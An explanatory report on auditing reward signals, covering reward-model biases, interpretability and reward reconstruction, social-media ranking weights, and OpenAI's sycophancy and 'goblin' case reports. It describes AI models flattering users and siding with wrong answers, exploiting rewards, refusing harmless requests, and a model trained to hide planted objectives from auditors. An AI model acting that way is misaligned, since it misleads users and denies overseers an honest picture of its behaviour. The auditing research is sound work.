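To test whether a reward model favours long answers, an auditor can rewrite an answer to change its length, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. Comparing the scores of unrelated long and short answers can't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be more thorough. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change other things as well.

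*RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem by testing whether starting a text with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, changes its reward. One text that started with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to the vowel. *RATE* instead has the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the vowel, then compares the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. According to *RATE*, the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly a result of comparisons that skip the second rewrite.

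Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions, in which one answer exaggerated the feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same preference data scored it. The models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs.

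A reward model's strong preference may match what people want. The models nearly always scored the version with a list higher, but their scores conflicted with the judges' choices on only about 15% of the pairs, because most people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half. An auditor who had measured only the models' preferences would have flagged lists as the worst problem.

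The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that a model can learn to rely on. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a remedy by further training the models with added pairs in which the exaggerated answer counts as the worse one. Disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. This supports their diagnosis, although more than four-fifths of the disagreement remained.

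Newer reward models have different faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. The oldest model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the lengths were similar, but picked it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but padded one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

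This reversal would not have shown up in a simple correlation. One of the newer models gave lower scores to padded answers in the controlled test, but on RewardBench 2 it tended to score longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the longer answers in that benchmark are better.

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, which reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. The models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

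Developers can run such comparisons on their own rewards, as OpenAI did when it compared outputs with and without the word "goblin". But these comparisons only test features that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly addresses this by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and keeping those that pass counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining three reward models on data built from such findings improved their results on two tests of bias.

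Single-feature tests also miss combinations. A model might reward lists only in long answers, for example, and ten features already form 45 pairs.

### Measuring contributions inside the network

An auditor with the model's parameters can follow the score through the network. A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, its final internal state, and computes the score as

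r = w·h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights of the same length as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Each layer of the network has two components, one that moves information between words and one that processes it further. Each component adds its own list of numbers to a running total, and the final total is h. The score is therefore also a sum, with one number for each component.

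Suppose w is (2, −1), and two components add (3, 1) and (1, 4) to h. The first contributes 2×3 − 1 = 5 points and the second contributes 2×1 − 4 = −2 points. Together they make h (4, 5), so the score is 8 − 5 = 3, leaving out the constant.

In a chatbot, the last step produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher has to choose which to explain. A reward model has only one output, so w provides a natural scale. The same multiplication works for a whole layer, a single component or any pattern in h, and the result is always in units of reward. *reward-lens*, a software library released in April 2026, applies this idea throughout.

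Its developer tested it on two 32-layer models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. One was a single-score model from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, and the other was ArmoRM, which has 19 scores and a gating network. In the Skywork model, the score difference between two answers typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In both models, the last component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness.

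ArmoRM has no single w, because its gating network changes the weights with every prompt. By default, the library uses the average of the 19 directions, which gives every score the same weight. The results for ArmoRM may therefore reflect a weighting that the model rarely uses.

A large contribution doesn't show that a component matters to the outcome. To test whether it does, the developer replaced each component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the other answer and measured how far the score moved. On average, components with larger contributions did not have larger effects. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last component contributed 5.6 points, but replacing it barely changed the score, while replacing a component in the first layer moved the score by 30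 points.

The developer's explanation is that other parts of the network make up for the loss of a late component, but this cannot explain the result for the last component, since nothing comes after it. That component may simply add about the same amount to both answers. The 30-point effect is also hard to interpret. Answers on helpfulness usually differ by only about 6 points, so the replacement may have put the network into a state that no real answer produces. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, which is enough to warn against reading contributions as causes but too few to say how often contributions and causal effects differ.

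The library also checks for conflicts between reward terms by computing the cosine of the angle between their directions in h. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites, and the library reports a conflict when it is below −0.3. For helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, the cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so the library reported no conflicts. This doesn't rule out conflicts, because two directions with a positive cosine can still rank a particular pair of answers in opposite orders. The published result also covers only these four broad qualities, although the library can compare ArmoRM's 19 scores directly.

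The names of such directions can also be misleading. In the Skywork model, moving h in either the "confidence" direction or the "hedging" direction raised the score. These should be near opposites, so at least one of them probably captures something other than its name.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues used directions to intervene on the score itself. They averaged the final internal state over padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents padding. They then removed it:

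h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along p, and the model computes its score from the rest. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Removing the directions changed the scores as predicted, which is good evidence that the directions carried the biases.

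The right amount to remove (α) varies between models. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level each model favoured and whether it could identify the correct answer. For one model, α = 1 raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For another, α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. An auditor would therefore need to know both α and which directions the developer had removed.

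The method failed for agreement with users because it couldn't reduce a model's agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing its agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Some biases seem to share their internal representation with qualities that developers want to reward.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's internal state without being told which to look for, unlike the methods so far. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, which single entries in the internal state rarely do.

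Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons that concerned safety. Their autoencoder used a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They ranked the features by

s = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A and B are a feature's total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and C is the average of A + B over all features. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 features with the highest rating.

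The top feature, number 1472, shows that the labels can be hard to use. GPT-4o labeled it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s is 0.59, so it was more active on the answers annotators preferred for safety. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harmful material, including refusals. Someone who relied on the label would conclude that the model rewards harmful content.

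Shi and colleagues checked the features by using them to choose which training comparisons to corrupt. They reversed the labels of 5% of the comparisons and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's RewardBench scores.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
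| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features picked out the comparisons that teach safety, because reversing those comparisons damaged safety and left chat performance intact. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst by the same measure raised the safety score to 94.2. Both checks changed the training data, and neither switched off a feature in a trained model to see whether the score changed, so the features may only correlate with what the model uses.

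The filtering also limits what the method can find. Shi and colleagues wanted a clean measure of safety, so they discarded features that separate preferred from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. Those features may interest an auditor most, because a safety reward should not depend on length or polite phrasing.

### From behaviour back to reward

Outsiders rarely get access to a company's reward model, but they can often sample outputs from the chatbot trained on it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward from such outputs. They start from the formula for the best policy under RLHF, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Turned round, it gives

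r(y) = β · log(p_tuned(y) / p_start(y)) + a constant for each prompt

If training raises one answer's probability from 1% to 3% and lowers another's from 2% to 1%, their probabilities change by factors of 3 and 0.5, so the first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by β·log 6, or about 1.8β.

Christian and colleagues used the same formula to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. In all 21 Llama-Gemma pairs they compared, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

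Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward without needing the probabilities. They train a new network to recognise which of five answers came from the tuned model when the other four came from the original, and they use the score it learns to assign as the reconstructed reward. They tested this on language models tuned with five known reward models, so they could compare each reconstruction with the actual reward model. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89, and ArmoRM was the hardest to recover.

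They also trained new language models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the originally tuned models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because a reconstructed reward can have low error and still train a model that scores poorly on the original reward.

They then applied a sparse autoencoder to the reconstructed reward and multiplied each feature by the final weights to get its contribution in units of reward. They flagged features that contributed unusually much to the reward for answers already known to exploit it. For a reward that favoured length, they flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. Given one exploiting answer and one normal answer, the flagged features identified the exploiting one 86% to 91% of the time, compared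 with 68% to 72% for the reward score alone.

An intervention also supported this diagnosis. When Beigi and colleagues retrained a model with a penalty on the flagged features, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

The method needs 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it is better at explaining a known kind of exploitation than at discovering a new one. Because it works from the two models' outputs, it also can't detect that a reward favours a behaviour neither model produces, even though longer training might eventually bring that behaviour out. If a company tuned its chatbot in several stages, the reconstruction would combine the effects of all of them.

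### A hidden objective with a known answer

An audit is hard to judge when nobody knows what it should have found. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues set up in 2025 to get round this problem. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they rate recipes more highly for containing chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases, and researchers then tried to discover its hidden objective. Three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only query the model failed.

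The game tested audits of a language model that had absorbed beliefs about rewards, so it doesn't establish how well the same teams would audit a reward model. Its great advantage is that the organisers had installed the beliefs themselves, so they could check the teams' answers without a further intervention.

*Diff Mining* later used the game to test a method that compares a model's token scores before and after fine-tuning. The tokens it picked out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which belong to hidden beliefs, and "AI", which points to the theme those beliefs share. An auditor would still have to work out what the tokens mean. For example, one belief is that reward models penalise a particular construction in Kotlin code, but an auditor who saw only the word "Kotlin" wouldn't know which construction it was or that it lowers the score. Beliefs about chocolate and Kotlin also have distinctive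 vocabulary, while a preference for vague or flattering answers might not stand out in a list of tokens.

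## Observation of recommender systems whose ranking formulas became public

Outsiders can sometimes compare the formula that a deployed system uses to rank posts with the posts that people end up seeing, although there is no planted answer to find, as there is in the auditing game. The best-known cases are Facebook, whose weights became public through leaked documents, and X (formerly Twitter), which published its own.

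Both companies have ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + … + wₙ·Pₙ

Each P is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take one action, such as a like. The score therefore depends on both the post and the viewer, so two people can see the same two posts in opposite orders even though the weights are identical.

### Facebook's reaction weights

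In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus described how Facebook had weighted these reactions over time in *The Washington Post* in October 2021, using internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. From 2017, a reaction counted five times as much as a like, because posts that drew reactions tended to keep people on the site. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

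| When | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Anger was the least used reaction. According to a 2020 document, Facebook users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at the original weight of 5, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as much to the total as likes did, so an auditor who looked at average contributions might have ignored them. But they were concentrated on certain posts, and Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

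That April, Facebook introduced a mechanism to demote posts that attracted disproportionate anger. The ranking formula still gave an angry reaction four times the weight of a like, so the system both promoted and demoted these posts. The documents don't make clear where the company used the demotion or what effect it had. Employees also proposed giving different reactions different weights, but the weights stayed equal until September 2020.

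When Facebook set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This suggests that the term had a lot of influence on some posts despite its small average contribution, though Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, which may have contributed to the results. An outsider could not have learned this much from the weights alone, because they don't show which kinds of post make people angry.

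### The 2023 list

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. In the main code, the ranking weights were adjustable parameters with a default value of 0. The working values came from a second repository, according to ernests in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. They included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A predicted report had a weight of about −369, according to helloai in *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

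Sources disagree even on this short list. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, quotes an early reading in which a like is worth half a retweet and a reply is worth 27 retweets. With a like at 0.5, the reply weight is 27, twice the figure that ernests gives. The figures probably differ because the file changed. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that it had already changed once since its release. Platforms adjust such weights often, so a published list is useful only while the company keeps it up to date. In early 2026, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* still gave the older figure.

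### Code without weights

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the platform's new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. According to its documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a network based on the Grok language model predicts a viewer's actions, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. X left out the weights "for security reasons".

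The next major update came on 15 May. In that version, helloai lists 19 predicted actions, while *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) counts 22 signals. The code gave no values for the weights, which X could set while the system was running. X's documentation also said the company had eliminated all hand-engineered features and most heuristics. That made the code shorter to read but moved more of the ranking decisions into the network, where outsiders can't read them.

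Some articles still made claims that depended on undisclosed weights. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* compared actions using a ratio of 13.5, then said that nobody knew whether it was right. The figure matches the 2023 reply weight, so it may have come from the old system. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the January release hid the weights, yet warned businesses that reports from a tiny fraction of users could sink a post entirely. Nobody could know this without the weight on a report. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, told Engadget that people offering advice on how to go viral "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

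### The August 2026 weights

On 13 August 2026, X added a configuration file with the weights. Three readings of the file agree on the main values: a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, "Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like"), a walk-through of the code (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*), and a marketing agency's guide (*X published the real rules of reach*, 2026).

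| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

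The number of terms in the formula is less certain. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives about sixty predictions, but the agency's table of "full numbers" has 20 weights, one of which is 0. The two counts may cover different things, since a prediction with a weight of 0 is in the code but doesn't affect the score.

The smallest nonzero weight, which applies to the time someone is expected to spend on a post, is another example of why weights are hard to compare without their units. If the program uses the raw number of seconds, an expected 10 seconds adds 0.04 points. The weight on a like is 125 times larger, but a like needs a predicted probability of 8% to add as much.

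The order of the penalties is also odd. Blocking someone is a stronger step than marking one post as uninteresting, but its penalty is smaller. A comment in the code explains that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. A reader therefore can't separate the two without knowing how common each action is.

### One report and 468 likes

The weight for a report is 468 times the weight for a like in size (234 versus 0.5), and soon after the release people were claiming that one report cancels out 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that a single report "can destroy your entire post". On 14 August, X added an explanation to the code that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, and that the numbers of likes and reports it has already received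 don't enter the sum.

Suppose the program has to rank a holiday photo and an angry political post for one viewer. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out all other actions.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
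| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | **0.093** | | **0.143** |

The political post wins, although this viewer is 20 times as likely to report it and less than half as likely to like it.

Now suppose that the photo has 400 likes and no reports, and the political post has 10,000 likes and 30 reports. Someone who multiplied these counts by the weights would get 200 for the photo and 5,000 − 7,020 = −2,020 for the political post, and would expect the formula to rank the political post very low. A second viewer might never see that post. If her chance of reporting it is 0.1% and her other probabilities match the first viewer's, the report term is −0.234 and the total is −0.044.

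The weight on reports is large because reports are rare. According to X's comment, as Antipov relays it, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Averaged over all posts, reports therefore subtract less than 0.234 points for every 0.5 that likes add, so the report term is less than half the size of the like term even though its weight is 468 times as large.

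Real reports can still matter, because the network learns from what people do. According to X's comments, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the person who made it saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a private chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

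It is hard to avoid mistaking the formula's predicted probabilities for counts. Antipov explains the distinction correctly, but under a headline that contains the same mistake about copied links. The agency's guide tells readers to think in predictions instead of counts, then says that one report "outweighs a big pile of likes". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 version used the actual numbers of likes and replies, although the Knight Institute describes predicted probabilities in the 2023 formula too. He may have meant another part of the old system. X's formula is short and uses only multiplication and addition, so if people who study it still misread it, publishing a longer one without an explanation would probably not make it legible.

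### A bonus for mutual follows

X's formula also grew as the company fixed problems with it. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that data on mutual follows (pairs of people who follow each other) "was missing from the algo". As a result, people's posts reached fewer of their friends, and fewer friends appeared in the replies. Bier said this made the reply section feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

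The August code remedies this by adding a bonus of 15 to the reply weight of 5 for an original post by a mutual follow, so a predicted reply counts for 20. If the holiday photo comes from a mutual follow, its reply term rises from 0.025 to 0.100 and its total score from 0.093 to 0.168, which puts it ahead of the political post.

The bonus depends strongly on the predicted chance of a reply. If the model predicts a 1% chance that the viewer will reply to a friend's post, the bonus adds 0.15 points, as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like. At 0.01%, it adds 0.0015 points. A friend whose posts the viewer likes but never answers gains almost nothing, which is not what most people would expect from a "boost" for friends.

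X could presumably have addressed the same complaint by lowering the weight on replies to strangers. It added a bonus instead, which left the general weight alone but made the listed reply weight of 5 wrong for an important group of posts. Readers of the main table need to know about this exception to work out those posts' scores. To X's credit, the repository documents the change from start to finish, so outsiders can connect the term to the fault it was meant to fix, which is seldom possible with published robot rewards.

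### What happens after the sum

The weighted sum isn't the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that the program then makes, in this order.

| Adjustment | What it does |
|---|---|
| Floor | Turns negative totals into tiny positive ones, keeping their order |
| Help for new authors | Can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around position 15 or 16 |
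| Author diversity | Multiplies an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and so on, down to a minimum of 0.25 |
| Posts from outside the network | Multiplies posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, along with replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow |
| Variety | Rearranges roughly the top 150 posts so that similar ones aren't together |

These adjustments can reverse the order that the weights produce. Suppose the viewer follows the person who posted the holiday photo, but that person doesn't follow back. The photo gets no mutual-follow bonus and scores 0.093. The political post is by a stranger, so its score falls from 0.143 to 0.107, which still ranks it above the photo. But if the stranger already has a higher-scoring post in the same batch, the political post's score falls to 0.067, which ranks it below the photo.

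The configuration describes the author adjustment with only two numbers, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. A reader might reasonably take this to mean multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The values in the table instead follow

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. An author's second post therefore keeps 62.5% of its score instead of 50%. As with the robot penalty that may or may not have included a square root, the settings are ambiguous without the code that uses them.

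A separate system then decides which posts the viewer may see. The program selects 50 posts and shows 35, leaving room for some to be removed. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow face 26 more checks than posts from accounts they do follow, so a spam label can hide a post from strangers while the author's followers still see it. Finally, the program may rearrange posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable content. Someone who studies the weights to learn why a post reached few people could miss the cause, because the post may have failed one of these later checks.

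### Audits of what people saw

Researchers can also audit a feed by its results, without its code or weights. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the posts that X promoted with what its users said they valued. They surveyed 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, from a standard theory in psychology. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm assembles, and "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow.

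X's "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, and Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, report that the mismatch was greater for left-leaning users.

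Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may be the cause. People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, but a system that predicts replies treats a furious answer and a friendly one alike. This is another case of a misleading name. The term measures replies accurately, but it is a mistake to read a reply as a sign that the person wants more of the same.

The August weights fit this explanation, since a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like of equal probability, but they don't prove it. The study came out only days after the weights, so its data must come from an earlier period, when the weights may have been different. Isolating the effect of replies would require changing the reply weight for some users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's, which X could do easily but outsiders can't.

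In an earlier experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to favour, and a program reordered the posts accordingly. The new order was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement-based feed. This result is compatible with a formula that doesn't take people's values into account, so it is weaker than that of Epstein and colleagues, who found a formula that tends to work against those values. The engagement-based feeds also expressed personal values more strongly than social ones, with average scores of 4.14 and 1.55, although both scores varied widely between feeds.

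Epstein and colleagues built a browser extension that reranks posts by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that ranking by stated values instead of engagement could leave people with feeds that only echo their tastes. The researchers also mention ranking posts by values that people on opposing sides share.

X had not formally responded to the study by 19 August, according to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (IT之家, 2026). But Bier, whom the report describes as X's former head of product, said that the company had since changed the algorithm and that recommendations of "ragebait" had fallen by a factor of ten. He may be right, but he did not define ragebait in a way that would let others repeat the measurement. Researchers should be able to detect a change of that size by collecting the same users' feeds again.

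In a 2023 trial published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users of the platform to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on made users' political opinions more conservative. The effects persisted after users went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026). Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

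Because users were assigned to feeds at random, the trial is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing feeds. However, it tested the whole system, so it doesn't show which weight or prediction was responsible. The trial took place in the year Twitter published its first list of weights. That list had no item about politics, so someone who had read only the weights would have had no reason to expect the shift. It could have come from the kinds of post that attract replies, the accounts that were most active, or something in the rest of the code.

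### What the releases let outsiders check

Thickstun called the January release a "redacted" version of the algorithm that falsely suggested outsiders could use it for oversight. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks, said the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever its formula. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, also doubted that publishing part of the code would clarify much, because Grok's role in ranking posts was unclear.

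The August release answers some of this criticism. It contains the weights, the code for training the network and serving its predictions, and synthetic data for small experiments. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, reports that the release still lacks the trained network X uses and that X blanked out several cutoffs in the safety rules by setting them to 9.99. If the guide is right, outsiders can check what the formula does with a set of predictions but can't find out what the model would predict for a real post, so the arithmetic for the holiday photo had to use invented probabilities.

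X said in August that people should be able to find out for themselves whether a platform limits their reach, "whether the system is fair", and why they see particular content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). For the first of these, X began testing a tool that shows users which labels might have limited the visibility of their account or posts. This could help an individual more than the code does, because it concerns their own posts. Fairness is harder to check because a researcher would need to compare many people's feeds, and the European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over researchers' access to its data.

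Published code also doesn't prove what is running on X's servers. Musk seemed to accept this in July 2026. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Reviewers would have to repeat this check, because X can change the weights at any time. A dated record of every change would probably help auditors most, because they could then match a study of people's feeds with the weights in force at the time.

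The main argument for keeping weights secret is that people will exploit them. The Knight Institute acknowledged this risk in 2023 without treating it as a reason for secrecy, and X evidently came to think it tolerable, since in August it published the weights it had withheld in January. Secrecy hadn't prevented attempts to exploit the ranking, as PiunikaWeb (2026) was already advising people after the January release to leave "hooks" that invite replies and to be slightly contrarian. Authors also can't raise their scores directly, because the formula uses predictions about viewers. They have to write posts that viewers are likely to act on, or make the model mispredict what viewers will do.

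Publishing the weights seems to redirect authors' effort. The agency's guide tells them to concentrate on posts people will forward, because a copied link has the largest positive weight. That could be harmless or even good for readers, but the weight is large partly because few people copy links. If authors learned to raise the probability of a copied link from 0.1% to 0.5%, the term would grow from 0.02 to 0.10 points, twice what a 10% chance of a like contributes. X would then have to lower the weight or add another condition.

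## Case reports of added reward signals in language model training

X has published the weights of its ranking formula. Outsiders have nothing comparable for the rewards used to train the leading chatbots, so much of what they know comes from accounts that developers write after something has gone wrong.

### A thumbs-up reward and flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

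OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

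Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and two changes each shift the balance 0.6 points towards flattery. The frank answer still wins by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 with both. OpenAI published no such numbers and doesn't say whether the weight on the primary signal changed, but in this example the signal loses influence even though its weight stays the same.

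OpenAI's tests missed the fault. Its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look specifically for flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the signal had trained the model to improve. The model could have passed by becoming either more flattering or more useful.

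After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block a launch over such problems even if the metrics looked good.

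All of these changes concern testing and approval. OpenAI doesn't say whether it later dropped the thumbs signal, reduced its weight or left it unchanged. It also doesn't describe a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the fault came from that signal.

The first statement had revealed even less. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy on OpenAI's forum, mentions thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of training and says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI disclosed that the update had introduced a new reward in a second post three days later. In a comment in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, welcomed the second post but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

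### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and OpenAI investigated again.

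This time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one personality setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" ChatGPT, whose system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, and OpenAI had added a reward to encourage this style in training. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other settings.

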